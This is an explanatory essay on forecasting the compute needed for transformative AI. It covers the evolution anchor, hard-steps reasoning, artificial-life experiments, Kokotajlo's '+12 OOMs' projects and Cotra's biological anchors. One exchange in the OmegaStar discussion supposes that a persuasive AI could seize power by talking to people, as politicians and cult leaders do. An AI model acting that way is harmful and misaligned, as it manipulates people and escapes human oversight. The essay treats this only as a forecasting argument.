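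Sempere's least computationally demanding example is the video game Minecraft, which runs on hardware with a peak of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running such hardware for a billion years would add only 5 × 10^27 FLOP to the total, and that a computer used for simulating the atmosphere would add 4 × 10^29. Both are negligible compared with 10^41. But one computer running Minecraft can't simulate an environment for 10^21 worms, so the estimate depends on how the required computation grows with the number of animals.

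Simulating the world may be feasible if the computation needed per square meter doesn't depend on how many animals live there. Using as much computation for the world as for the brains would only double the total, and it would provide one computer capable of running Minecraft for every 25 square meters of the Earth's surface. If every worm needs its own such computer, the total rises to 5 × 10^48 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt report that *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* arrives at 10^60 FLOP if the simulation has to track atoms. That estimate allows only one FLOP per atom per second, which is almost certainly too little.

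Shulman and Bostrom had anticipated the objection. They doubt that copying nature as closely as possible is the best way to evolve intelligence, and suggest an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning and general problem solving. Programs were already learning in very abstract environments, such as simple games and symbolic mathematics. A good test might also measure a creature's competence with far less computation than simulating its whole life would take.

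That is plausible, but it changes the argument. If the plan relies on a world that takes little compute to simulate and rewards general intelligence, someone has to work out how to design that world, so the plan lacks more than compute. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to specify the simplest environment that would work and gave up. They noted that the attempt bases the estimate on speculation about what evolution might have taken rather than on what it actually took.

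Another objection they collected, from Jennifer Lin, is that a genetic algorithm can search only the designs its programmer has allowed for. Evolution searched through brains with complicated wiring that can change during an animal's life, and nobody knows how to specify a set of designs that rich.

Sempere concludes that someone who tracks AI forecasts carefully and gives the evolution anchor little weight should shift their own forecast by perhaps 0.1%, and someone who greatly preferred Cotra's forecast to those of other researchers by perhaps 10%. The shift could be much larger for anyone who relied mainly on the evolution anchor. Sempere still thinks that a literal rerun of evolution would have a high chance of producing human-level intelligence.

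### How much of evolution was waste

The estimate might also be too high, because natural selection rewards reproduction rather than intelligence. A bigger brain uses more energy and delays maturity, and where most animals die young, they have little time to benefit from learning. Much of the selection acted on contests between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and can get stuck with a design that no small change improves. A programmer could avoid some of this inefficiency, for instance by testing only for intelligence and making the tests gradually harder.

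Shulman and Bostrom expect large savings but can't say how large. They write that the savings "could be 5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude." The least demanding version of the one-year run needs 10^34 FLOP per second. Saving five orders of magnitude would reduce that to 10^29 FLOP per second, about 70 million times the capacity of the largest AI data center. Saving ten would reduce it to the capacity of about 700 such data centers, and saving 25 would reduce it to 10^9 FLOP per second, which is less than a phone can do.

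The most optimistic of these combinations, 3 × 10^16 FLOP in total, is easy to reject for the methods people have tried. Researchers have run genetic algorithms with much more computation than that without getting anything close to human intelligence. The remaining combinations still span a very wide range. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the savings would be large enough to make the argument from evolutionary algorithms work, and they put more hope in the argument from difficulty.

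### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Both arguments assume that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck to produce intelligence. Its success on Earth, the one planet we know well, doesn't establish this, because even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10^1000, the inhabitants of that planet will still find that it evolved there. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because evidence can be seen only where observers exist.

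Shulman's talk uses sonar as an example. Bats and dolphins have it, so it probably isn't extremely hard to evolve. Their sonar is informative because intelligent creatures could easily have found themselves on a planet without any. Intelligence on Earth isn't informative in the same way, because we could not have found ourselves on a planet without it.

How much we can conclude from our existence depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Suppose a million planets have life. If intelligence is easy to evolve, it appears on one in ten of them, and there are 100,000 civilizations. If it is hard, it appears on one in 100,000, and there are ten civilizations. Before accounting for our own existence, we consider the two hypotheses equally likely.

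Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), we should each think of ourselves as someone picked at random from a group of observers called the reference class. If the class is everyone who belongs to an evolved civilization, then on both hypotheses 100% of them live on a planet where evolution produced intelligence. The observation is equally probable either way, so the odds stay at 1 to 1.

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), our existence also favors hypotheses on which more observers like us exist, in proportion to the number of those observers. If all the civilizations are the same size, the odds become 100,000 to 10, and the probability that intelligence is easy to evolve rises from 50% to 99.99%.

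SSA does give an answer for sonar. If 1% of civilized planets have sonar under one theory and 90% under another, then finding it on Earth favors the second theory by 90 to 1.

SIA therefore supports the evolutionary arguments very strongly, perhaps too strongly. With Shulman and Bostrom's figure of one planet in 10^1000, it would outweigh evidence that favored the hard hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one. They point out that SIA also makes a person certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, provided that person initially gave the idea a nonzero probability. Many people object to reaching such confident conclusions from almost no data.

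Lukas Finnveden's 2019 analysis also took into account that we see no sign of other civilizations. If civilizations were very common, one of them would probably have reached our galaxy by now. SIA raises the estimate of how common they are and this observation limits it, so the analysis concludes that civilizations are about as common as they can be without our having noticed any. On that estimate, other civilizations would, on average, already have settled about 95% of the space we could ever reach by the time we arrived.

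Finnveden also reached much the same practical advice without SIA. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* describes this as a decision-theoretic approach. If many civilizations like ours face the same choice and reason in the same way, the choice has more effect in a universe that contains many of them, so people who care about the total outcome should act as if they live in such a universe. This may be good advice, but it is not evidence that evolution was easy. Even on SIA, intelligence could appear on only a tiny fraction of planets, though nowhere near as few as one in 10^1000.

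### Octopuses, crows and locks

People who reject SIA have to look at the details of evolutionary history. The steps that led to humans may have been lucky without our being able to tell, because observers will always find that those steps happened. This bias doesn't apply to steps in other branches of the tree of life.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless have good memories, communicate visually and use tools. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, hide food and deceive thieves, and one captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull up a bucket of food. Elephants, which are also intelligent, split from our line about 100 million years ago. So fairly complex intelligence evolved several times from the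 same simple beginning, which is hard to explain if it took extraordinary luck each time.

This conclusion is open to several objections. Nervous systems may have evolved only once, so they could have been arbitrarily difficult to evolve. The wormlike ancestor may have had some lucky feature that later made large brains possible. Similarly, eyes evolved in many lineages, but always with light-sensitive proteins that a common ancestor already had. It may also be impossible to extend an octopus brain to human level, much as a chess program can't be extended to other subjects. Only one species has reached human-level intelligence, although this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first species to get there may prevent any others from doing so.

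A second clue is that intelligence took a large part of the Earth's habitable lifetime to evolve, as the physicist Brandon Carter noticed in 1983. Nautilus' *We Might Not Be So Strange* goes through three possible explanations. The two timescales might be similar by coincidence, since one depends on the physics of stars and the other on biology. Evolution might usually be much faster and have been unusually slow here. Or it might usually be so slow that most planets run out of time, and the Earth was lucky. Carter preferred the last explanation, and thought the Earth was lucky to get through a few "hard steps," each of which would normally take longer than the planet stays habitable.

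The economist Robin Hanson explained what such steps would look like afterward. In his example, someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The easiest should take a hundredth of an hour and the hardest a hundred hours. Nearly everyone fails, and we hear only about those who succeed. Their hard locks all seem to have taken about the same time, perhaps a quarter of an hour each, because anyone who took longer ran out of time. The same would be true of a lock that should take a million years. The time left after the last lock is also about as long as a hard lock took.

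The Earth has perhaps 1.1 billion habitable years left out of about 5.5 billion, so intelligence appeared when roughly four fifths of the time had gone. If there were n hard steps and all of them happened in time, the chance that they were finished this early is

(4/5)^n

For n = 7 the chance is 21%, which is Hanson's figure. It is about 1% for n = 20 and about two in ten billion for n = 100. Luck therefore can't have helped with hundreds of separate steps. Watson, in *Implications of an anthropic model of evolution for emergence of complex life*, puts the number of steps below ten, with four as the best guess. According to a letter in Inference, much of the literature finds that two to ten steps fit the Earth's history.

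The model also limits when the hard steps could have happened. They should be spread out over billions of years, and the human line split from chimpanzees only 6 million years ago, so Shulman and Bostrom are confident that at most one hard step has happened since. It would be good news for AI if the difficult part of intelligence were the last stretch from ape to human, and better still if the hard steps were things like the first cells or multicellular bodies, which a programmer doesn't have to reproduce. But a lucky early brain design would also count as a hard step, and a programmer might well need to reproduce one.

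Erdil worked out how much compute it would take to make up for the luck. When the time available is much shorter than n hard steps would usually take, the chance of completing them all grows as the nth power of that time. With four steps, doubling the time makes success sixteen times as likely, whereas simulating a second planet only doubles the chance. One long run is therefore a much better use of compute than many short ones.

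Hanson's model of expanding civilizations suggests that a planet has about a 1 in 10^20 chance of producing one. To make success likely, the run has to be 10^(20/n) times longer, where n is the number of steps. With ten steps, the factor is 100, which raises Cotra's estimate from 10^41 to 10^43 FLOP. With Watson's four, it is 100,000, for a total of 10^46. With one step, it is 10^20. Ahuja and Schmidt summarize Erdil's correction as zero to six orders of magnitude. These figures all rely on Hanson's model and very little data, but they suggest that the anchor may still be informative even if evolution on Earth was lucky.

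### What artificial evolution has produced

Researchers have run evolution on computers since the 1950s, when the mathematician Nils Barricelli filled a computer's memory with numbers that copied themselves according to simple rules. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) emphasizes that the replicators formed through interactions between simpler elements and that Barricelli did not design them.

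The biologist Thomas Ray started with a designed replicator. His system Tierra, from the early 1990s, was a virtual computer filled with copies of one short program that could copy itself. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes how the copies mutated and competed for processor time and memory. The original program had 80 instructions. Parasites with 45 soon appeared, which had lost the code for copying and used their neighbors' code instead. Other programs evolved defenses, and some came to depend on each other. Ray had specified none of this, but only copying mattered in Tierra, and a shorter program can copy itself faster, so there was little selection pressure for intelligence.

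Avida, a later system of the same kind, gave programs extra processor time for performing logical operations on the numbers they received, with more time for harder operations. In 2003 Richard Lenski and colleagues reported that the hardest operation, which compares two numbers bit by bit and marks where they are equal, evolved in 23 of 50 populations. It evolved in none of another 50 populations in which they rewarded only that operation. The programs had to build it from simpler operations, which selection did not favor when they went unrewarded.

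Both systems began with a replicator that a person had written, whereas *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) began with random code. Its main experiment uses a "soup" of 131,072 random programs of 64 bytes each. The computer picks two at random, joins them end to end and runs the result, which can overwrite any part of its own code. Then it separates the two halves and returns them to the soup. There is no fitness function. Little happens at first, but self-replicating programs tend to appear after a while and take over, and more complex dynamics follow. This happens even without background mutation, because the programs change one another.

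Replication is easy to get, at least in this language. *BFF* (2026), named after the language, looks for simpler explanations of the same phenomena and credits a colleague with pointing out that random search also finds self-replicators quickly. The computer scientist John Koza had earlier found replicators in another language by random search. If random search finds the first replicator quickly, then the hard part is getting from a replicator to something that does more than replicate.

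Much of the work since then has studied that next stage. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) examines how programs come to replicate and perform functions together. In *Tapes Together Strong* (2026), computing uses energy, which programs must obtain by solving tasks jointly with others, so a program that destroys its neighbors loses its partners. Replicators arose from scratch there too, and they converged on strategies that did not destroy the others, even though both replicating and cooperating took several steps of computation.

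*Hash Chemistry* (2026) addresses a different limit, which is that most artificial worlds have only so many kinds of things that can matter. It scores groups of elements of any size with a hash function, a formula that turns any input into a scrambled number. A larger group might always score higher, so complexity can keep growing. But the scores are arbitrary, so a large structure that scores well doesn't necessarily do anything useful, and this kind of growth is not a step toward intelligence.

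Some researchers now evolve the worlds as well. *Evolving Many Worlds* (2026) uses neural cellular automata, grids in which a small neural network updates each cell based on its neighbors. It trains a population of these worlds, copying and varying the promising ones, with the aim of producing new discoveries indefinitely. In related work, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues had language models write competing programs for the game Core War instead of relying on random mutations. This search is probably much faster, but language models are trained on human writing, so its success would be weak evidence of what blind evolution could do from scratch.

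None of these systems has produced anything like an animal's intelligence, and even measuring their progress is difficult. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes that researchers do not fully agree on what counts as open-ended evolution, and that some proposed measures make sense only in Avida.

More compute alone would probably not have helped the smaller systems much. Lenski's two sets of populations had the same kind of hardware and the same mutations, and differed only in what their world rewarded. Tierra's programs were already good at what Tierra rewarded. One modern AI chip is roughly a hundred million times faster than a workstation from Ray's time, yet recent researchers have mostly tried to improve on Tierra by changing its rules.

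On the other hand, nobody has come close to testing the original argument. In the 2024 soup, replicators often appear within 16,000 rounds. Each pair of programs runs for at most 8,192 steps per round, so a run of that length takes about 10^13 steps. Cotra's anchor is 10^28 times larger. Life on Earth also consisted of single cells and simple organisms for some three billion years before animals with brains appeared, and an observer at that stage might have concluded that evolution had stalled. With vastly more compute, researchers could try far more worlds, and far richer ones. They would still have to find one in which each small gain in intelligence gives a net reproductive advantage, as the simpler operations did in Avida, and nobody knows how much compute that search would take.

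## A trillion times more compute for the methods of 2020

Rerunning evolution is one of five projects that Kokotajlo imagines in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*. The other four build on work researchers were already doing in 2020, such as training language models and running engineering simulations, so they don't require anyone to design a world that rewards intelligence first.

### The hypothetical

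In Kokotajlo's thought experiment, a "Compute Fairy" makes every computer a trillion times faster in 2016. Memory and bandwidth (the rate at which data moves within and between machines) grow by the same factor, a condition he added after publication. The deep learning boom then happens with the same ideas as in our world. DeepMind trains its game-playing program AlphaStar with 10^35 FLOP instead of 10^23, OpenAI makes the same jump with GPT-3, and a typical academic project gets 10^32 FLOP instead of 10^20. The fairy supplies no extra text, laboratories or researchers.

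Kokotajlo asks what AI projects could build in the following five years, and how likely it is that transformative AI appears by the end of 2020. He asks readers to ignore side effects, such as people taking AI safety more seriously, because the second question is a proxy for how likely it is that 10^35 FLOP or less would be enough to train a transformative model with the ideas of 2020.

The two versions can have different answers, because researchers with such computers could run far more experiments and might have found better algorithms than ours by 2020. Transformative AI would then arrive in the story partly because of new ideas, which the plainer question excludes.

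### The five projects

The first project, OmegaStar, is a larger version of AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar had about 10^8 parameters, a tenth of the number of synapses in a honeybee's brain. OmegaStar has ten million times as many, which Kokotajlo takes to be the size of a human brain. Training AlphaStar took 10^23 FLOP, so training OmegaStar on StarCraft with the same amount of practice would take 10^23 × 10^7 = 10^30 FLOP. Kokotajlo treats this as an upper limit, since larger networks seem to need less data to reach a given level. OmegaStar is then trained for just as long on each of the 30,000 games in the Steam online store. Kokotajlo puts the total at 10^34 FLOP, or 10% of the budget, but 30,000 × 10^30 is 3 × 10^34, or 30%. The rest goes to predicting text, images and video, and to a chatbot that talks with billions of people.

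OmegaStar has to learn skills that transfer from one game to another, and then to work outside games. If it learns 30,000 separate skills instead, it will be excellent at games but little else. A network of AlphaStar's type also has to remain trainable at that size. Some people Kokotajlo consulted worried that the error signal would fade as it passed through the larger network, making the network perform worse.

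The second project, Amp(GPT-7), begins with a transformer of 10^17 parameters trained on 10^17 pieces of text, audio and video. At six operations per parameter per token, training takes 6 × 10^34 FLOP. Kokotajlo extrapolates from scaling laws that the model's loss would be about a quarter of GPT-3's. The public then writes a library of functions for the model, which perform tasks such as breaking a vague question into concrete ones, making a plan, scoring a text for accuracy, searching the web or training a new copy of the model. Functions can call other functions. To check an article, for example, one function splits it into paragraphs, another extracts the factual claims, a third writes a search query for each claim, and a fourth compares the results with the claim. Kokotajlo calls this arrangement a bureaucracy. The most advanced bureaucracies run continuously, taking in information, leaving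 notes for later use and making plans that follow a written mission statement.

Finally, an evolutionary search improves the bureaucracies. It runs 50,000 of them for 100 million function calls each, copies and varies the best, and repeats this for 50,000 generations. If each call produces one token, which takes two operations per parameter, the search needs

2 × 10^17 × 10^8 × 50,000 × 50,000 = 5 × 10^34 FLOP

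Training and search together take 1.1 × 10^35 FLOP, close to the budget. But this assumes that each call uses one token, which is at most a word, and no function can make a plan in one word. If a call takes 1,000 tokens, the search needs 5 × 10^37 FLOP, 500 times the whole budget. With the compute left after training, the search could then test about two million bureaucracies instead of 2.5 billion, for instance 1,400 in each of 1,400 generations. That may still be plenty, since nobody knows how many generations the search needs. The project also depends on having a good way to score a bureaucracy after 100 million steps of work, and on whether a well-organized text predictor can carry out long projects.

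Crystal Nights, named after a short story, is the shortened rerun of evolution. Cotra estimates that the full rerun would take 10^41 FLOP, so the project has to be a million times more efficient than nature. Kokotajlo suggests starting with large-brained land animals, which might save one or two of the six orders of magnitude. Programmers could also make big brains easier to grow, let animals come back to life or pass on what they have learned, raise the mutation rate, and stop wasteful contests such as the one for bigger antlers. They could scatter monoliths that dispense food to any animal that solves a reasoning puzzle. Kokotajlo points out that dog breeders changed wolves much faster than natural selection did.

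Only the first of these savings has a numerical estimate, and it has a drawback, because a large brain takes more compute to simulate. At the 10^15 FLOP per second that Cotra assigns to a human brain, 10^35 FLOP is enough to simulate about three trillion animal-years. That is a population of 500,000 for six million years, roughly the time since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. The project therefore looks fairly promising if it can start from something like an ape, but nobody knows how to write a program for an ape's brain.

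The fourth project, Skunkworks, does engineering by simulation. Its precedent is an evolutionary search that used simulations to score candidate designs and produced a pair of antennas that flew on a NASA spacecraft. In tests, a pair of conventional antennas reached 38% efficiency and a pair of evolved ones reached 93%. Kokotajlo would use a million times more compute for each simulation, and another factor of a million to try 1,000 variations of a design over 1,000 generations.

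The first million-fold increase in compute makes the grid of a three-dimensional simulation only about 32 times finer, because halving the grid spacing requires eight times as many cells and usually twice as many time steps. Skunkworks would be transformative only if technology is held back by a shortage of good designs, rather than by materials, factories or gaps in our knowledge of what to simulate. Kokotajlo isn't sure that it would be a big deal, though he mentions nanomachines and the danger that small groups could build weapons of mass destruction.

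The last project is Neuromorph, a rough simulation of a human brain. It uses the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which takes 1.2 million FLOP per second per neuron, so a brain takes about 10^17 FLOP per second. Scanners in 2020 could not record enough detail to copy a particular person's brain, so the project copies what a scan shows and fills in the rest at random within biologically plausible limits. It then runs the result for a simulated year. The first brains would probably produce gibberish, so a search adjusts the unknown details over 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains. Simulating one brain for a year takes about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ten billion brains in the search take about 3 × 10^34, which fits the budget. The project works only if the neuron model includes whatever matters for learning and some of the early brains work slightly better than others, so that the search can select them.

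### From 90% to 80%

Kokotajlo's answer to the second question was 90%. It would have been 99% without an allowance for other people's opinions and unknown problems, because all five projects seemed likely to produce something transformative and there were surely others. Cotra's forecast implied about 50%.

Kokotajlo expected many readers to answer 10%, 20% or 50%, but nearly everyone who responded to a poll in the post agreed with the high figure. Later conversations did turn up people below 80%, and Kokotajlo worked through their reasons:

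- Scaling laws might break down, as arguably happened with an older type of network called the LSTM. Kokotajlo gave about a 15% chance that two of the projects would fail for this reason, and a 30% chance that the other three would then fail as well. Multiplying the two gives a 4.5% chance of total failure, so the answer would still be about 95%.
- Tasks that take a long time to complete might need far more training than short ones, in which case 10^35 FLOP would produce impressive chatbots but nothing transformative. Kokotajlo gave this 10%.
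- Unknown problems got another 5%.

The three together leave 0.955 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 82%, which Kokotajlo rounded to 80%. Some people wanted a further reduction because hard things tend to look easier than they are. Kokotajlo refused, arguing that the wish to seem respectable and not weird is a stronger bias in the other direction. The exercise lowered Kokotajlo's estimate, but it also made the case against that estimate seem weaker to Kokotajlo.

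The result depends heavily on how independent the projects' failures are. If each of the five had an even chance of success and they failed independently, at least one would succeed 97% of the time. If all five depended on the same unsolved problem, having five would be no better than having one. The projects overlap somewhat, since Amp(GPT-7), Crystal Nights and Neuromorph all use a search that selects for general competence, and so need a test of it that is hard to pass by luck or by a trick. Kokotajlo concedes that Skunkworks and Neuromorph are weaker than the rest, partly because people could have made the same case for them in earlier decades.

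### Large inputs and unstated outcomes

A reviewer of *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* liked the question much better than the examples. Forecasters usually choose a technology and estimate the compute it needs. Starting from the compute and asking what to build with it can reveal an easier route to the same result. But the examples, the reviewer wrote, "describe inputs, not outcomes", and leave readers to assume that big numbers must produce something amazing. Skunkworks, one of the examples, amounts to the observation that more compute would be useful for engineering simulations.

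The reviewer applied the point to the search over bureaucracies. Nobody had run a small version with GPT-3, although one with about 1,600 bureaucracies, 1,600 generations and 10,000 calls per run would have taken about 3% of the compute used to train GPT-3, at one token per call. If 1,600 generations are too few, the post gives no reason to think that 50,000 are enough.

Kokotajlo largely accepted this and said he had lacked the time and space to make the missing argument. He would have extended the measured trends to the imagined systems and added that larger networks had already gained abilities the trends did not predict, such as learning a new task from a few examples. He had also hoped that readers would criticize particular designs. He chose twelve orders of magnitude instead of six partly as a precaution, so that the post would be further from practical advice on how to build dangerous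 AI soon.

The reply works best for GPT-7, because scaling laws predict its loss, though not what it could do. Models with almost the same loss can differ widely in ability, as GPT-4o and o3 show, so a forecast of GPT-7's loss leaves most of the reviewer's question unanswered.

One reader criticized the OmegaStar design in the discussion under *Review of Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (Shimi, Collman and Perret, 2021). The reader argued that an AI that could seize power would have to plan over billions of steps in a world much more complicated than StarCraft, whereas OmegaStar practices on games that last thousands of steps. The extra compute needed for this, the reader argued, would bring the total back up towards Cotra's estimates. Kokotajlo answered that most of the ability to make long plans would carry over from shorter games, and that a very persuasive system could gain power by talking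 to people, as politicians and cult leaders do. Both were guessing about how well skills learned in games would transfer to the real world, and nobody had run an experiment near that scale.

### A worm with 302 neurons

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a more practical objection to Neuromorph. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and as *Whole Brain Emulation* recounts, biologists have known how they connect since at least 1986. Shah applied Neuromorph's recipe to the worm, with 100 generations of 100 brains, each running for one simulated day:

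302 neurons × 86,400 seconds × 1.2 million FLOP per second × 10,000 brains ≈ 3 × 10^17 FLOP

That was about three dollars' worth of computing. If the recipe works for people, Shah asked, why had nobody done it for worms?

Kokotajlo replied that Neuromorph only has to make something that works, not reproduce a real brain. In 2005, researchers had used a genetic algorithm to find settings that made a simulated worm behave somewhat like a real one, which might already count as success. Worms may also be harder to simulate per neuron. Every worm has the same 302 neurons in the same places, so its genes could give each neuron special instructions, while the human genome is far too small to do that for billions of neurons. Shah answered that even if a worm were a hundred times harder to simulate, the computing would cost only $300.

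The worm example rests on a general claim about projects that have been planned but not tried. Shah expects that anyone who tried Neuromorph would find many details the plan leaves open. He thinks a few guesses would produce gibberish and a search over all the options would use up the available compute. This is easy to believe, because Neuromorph can test ten billion brains, and ten open details with ten plausible options each give ten billion combinations. If only one combination works, a blind search could use up every test, and an eleventh detail would put most combinations out of reach. A guided search could do much better if a brain with seven details right behaves noticeably better than one with six. Kokotajlo expected this, having heard that neural networks tend to work even when their designers get things wrong. Shah thought nobody could settle the question by reasoning alone. Kokotajlo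 had already ranked Neuromorph as the least likely of the five, though still above 50%, and lowered the estimate somewhat.

Later work on brain simulation supports Shah on copying nature. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies a shortage of good experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* likewise describes the existing datasets on the worm as too small to model the whole animal. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) nevertheless suggests that scientists could re-create the brain function of a small animal within several years.

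Neuromorph would use search to make up for missing data, and one experiment shows both the appeal and the weakness of this approach. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a network based on the worm's wiring to a simulated fruit fly's body, and used reinforcement learning to train a second network to translate between them. The simulated fly walked, so training can get useful behavior out of a brain model that is wrong for the job. But a worm has no legs, so the second network probably supplied much of the walking, and success at the task doesn't show that the brain model contributed anything important.

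*What more compute does for brain-like models*, a reply to Shah, defends brain simulation but starts from a different model. It proposes scaling up the Blue Brain Project's detailed model of rodent cortex, which uses about 20,000 equations per neuron, to half the size of a human neocortex. Half should be enough, because children who lose one hemisphere to surgery can recover close to normal function. The author is 95% confident that this would produce general intelligence with twelve more orders of magnitude of compute, but only about 5% confident in each of two less detailed approaches. Shah predicts that the scaled-up model would fail.

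The 95% depends on the belief that the Blue Brain researchers have included every detail that matters. This is hard to check because the model has not yet had to perform tasks, and the largest version in the author's benchmarks has 219,000 neurons, while half a human neocortex has 13 billion. When Kokotajlo asked how the plan might fail and how likely each failure was, the author had not yet thought hard about it. Spiking neural networks, one of the less detailed approaches, offer a more practical test. The author estimates that training half a brain this way would take 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a hundredth of what Grok 4 used, so compute has not been the obstacle there for some time.

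### Twelve orders of magnitude and six

Shimi, Collman and Perret thought that the argument mattered only if a trillionfold increase was possible soon, and they found no defense of that in the post. They read Cotra's report as suggesting that such an increase would need several breakthroughs in hardware, which is hard to reconcile with an argument that no breakthroughs are necessary. Bandwidth also improves much more slowly than processing speed, so the added condition that everything grows together made the premise even less realistic.

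Kokotajlo replied that the reviewers had misread the argument. He meant the trillion as a way to estimate how much compute transformative AI needs, not as a prediction. He argued that a person who becomes confident that twelve more orders of magnitude would be enough should also raise the probability that six would be. One reviewer admitted reading "by the 10^35 mark" as "at the 10^35 mark", but still objected that a plan for doing something with a trillion dollars gives no reason to think a million would be enough.

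Kokotajlo compared the situation to guessing how much steel a local bridge will need. Someone who knows nothing about bridges might consider anything from a hundred to a billion tons. If they then learn that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons, they should drop the higher guesses and spread their probability over all the lower ones instead of concentrating it just below 450,000.

Another participant replied with an example involving two coins. The score is 1 if the first coin lands heads, which has a 50% chance. If it lands tails, the score is 2 if the second coin lands heads and 3 if it lands tails, each with a 25% chance overall. Suppose we see that the second coin is heads, which rules out a score of 3. Scaling up the remaining chances in proportion would raise the chance of a 1 to 67%, but the right answer is still 50%, because the coins are independent. Similarly, someone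 may think that a small increase in compute would suffice only if some unexpected method works. Learning that brute force succeeds at 10^35 FLOP should not change this person's estimate of whether the unexpected method works.

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 25% chance that six more orders of magnitude are enough, 25% that it takes seven to twelve, and 50% that it takes more. After considering the five projects, the forecaster lowers the chance that it takes more than twelve to 20%. Kokotajlo's rule then raises the other two probabilities to 40% each. The coin model keeps the probability for six at 25% and raises the one for seven to twelve to 55%. Kokotajlo objected that such a jump requires too much confidence about where the threshold lies, since anyone who finds the projects convincing at twelve orders of magnitude should find them almost as convincing at eleven or ten. The other participant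 agreed that the probability for the lower range should rise somewhat, but not in proportion.

How much it should rise depends on how well the projects survive a smaller budget. A millionfold increase over 2020 gives about 10^29 FLOP.

| Project | With 10^35 FLOP | With 10^29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| OmegaStar | A brain-sized network with full practice on 30,000 games | A tenth of its practice on one game |
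| GPT-7 | 10^17 parameters and 10^17 tokens | 10^14 parameters and 10^14 tokens |
| Crystal Nights | A millionth of Cotra's estimate for evolution | A trillionth |
| Skunkworks | A million times more compute per simulation, a million designs | A thousand times more compute per simulation, a thousand designs |
| Neuromorph | Ten billion brain-years, with compute to spare | About 30,000 brain-years |

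At 10^29 FLOP, the language model would still be nearly 600 times the size of GPT-3, with over 300 times the data. OmegaStar would have to be much smaller or play far fewer games, and the two biological searches would lose nearly all the compute they had for trial and error. Kokotajlo thought that a similar post on six orders of magnitude more compute would have been only somewhat less plausible. That seems right for the language model, but most of the confidence that came from having five separate projects would be gone.

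### The imagined bureaucracy and the agents of 2026

The language model is also the project that developers later built, on a much smaller scale. As of 2026, language-model agents can search the web, read images, write and run programs, keep notes between steps and hand parts of a task to other copies of the model. These are most of the functions in Kokotajlo's library. Models can also write new functions when they need them, which the post proposed as a further step.

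Organizing a model in this way can make a large difference, as Zeng and colleagues found with GPT-5.6 Sol on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Their result is the kind of measured outcome that the post's reviewer had found missing, but it comes from small games rather than years of independent work.

None of it took close to 10^35 FLOP. The smaller version of the plan would take 10^29 FLOP. Even Grok 4 used only about a two-hundredth of that, and according to Kaplan, most of the Claude models of 2026 used less than a thousandth.

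This success doesn't answer Kokotajlo's second question, which allows only the ideas of 2020, because the later models also benefited from better algorithms and heavy reinforcement learning. But it is evidence against the view that language models would remain mere text predictors however people organized them. The agents have not yet changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Two parts of the plan also remain untried at anything near the imagined scale: a model with 10^17 parameters and an evolutionary search through billions of whole bureaucracies.

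## From an intuition about compute to a forecast

To forecast when transformative AI will arrive, someone who believes that 10^35 FLOP would be enough also has to estimate when a developer could afford that much compute, or when better algorithms would make less compute sufficient. In the 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Cotra combined such an estimate with a probability distribution over the compute that a transformative model would need with 2020 methods. The method is called "biological anchors" because the distribution is based on brains, genomes and evolution.

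### Six anchors

Cotra considered six ways to guess the required compute and gave each a weight, which is the probability that it is roughly right.

| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from seconds or minutes of experience at a time | 10^31 | 20% |
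| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network, learning from hours or days at a time | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, learning from months or years at a time | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
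| None of these | More compute than any anchor suggests | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or 10^24 FLOP. This is only about three times the compute used to train GPT-3. Cotra multiplied it by a thousand, partly because AI systems need much more data than people do; GPT-3 had trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading. She then ruled out amounts of compute that a company had already used and discounted those a company could easily have afforded, since a transformative model would have been worth far more than its cost. That raised the median to 10^28 FLOP.

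The three neural network anchors carry 65% of the weight. Cotra guessed that a transformative model would perform about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her estimate for the brain. A subjective second is the time in which a model takes in as much data as a person does in one second, or three to four words for a reader. A network of the usual 2020 design that performed this much computation would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters. The compute to train it is

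training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

Here F is the FLOP per subjective second, H is the horizon length in subjective seconds, P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of training examples the model needs. In one of Cotra's calculations, K is 1,700 and α is 0.8, so the model needs about 6.5 × 10^14 examples, or two per parameter. If each example lasts 32 seconds, training takes 2 × 10^32 FLOP, and if each lasts a year, it takes 2 × 10^38. Cotra used a range of values for each input, and her medians are somewhat lower than these.

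The genome anchor keeps the long horizon but cuts the number of parameters to 750 million. It assumes that evolution searched through compact genomes instead of all possible brains. Cotra was skeptical, because on this view a model that could learn new video games as fast as people do would have cost less than $3 million to train, and nobody had built one.
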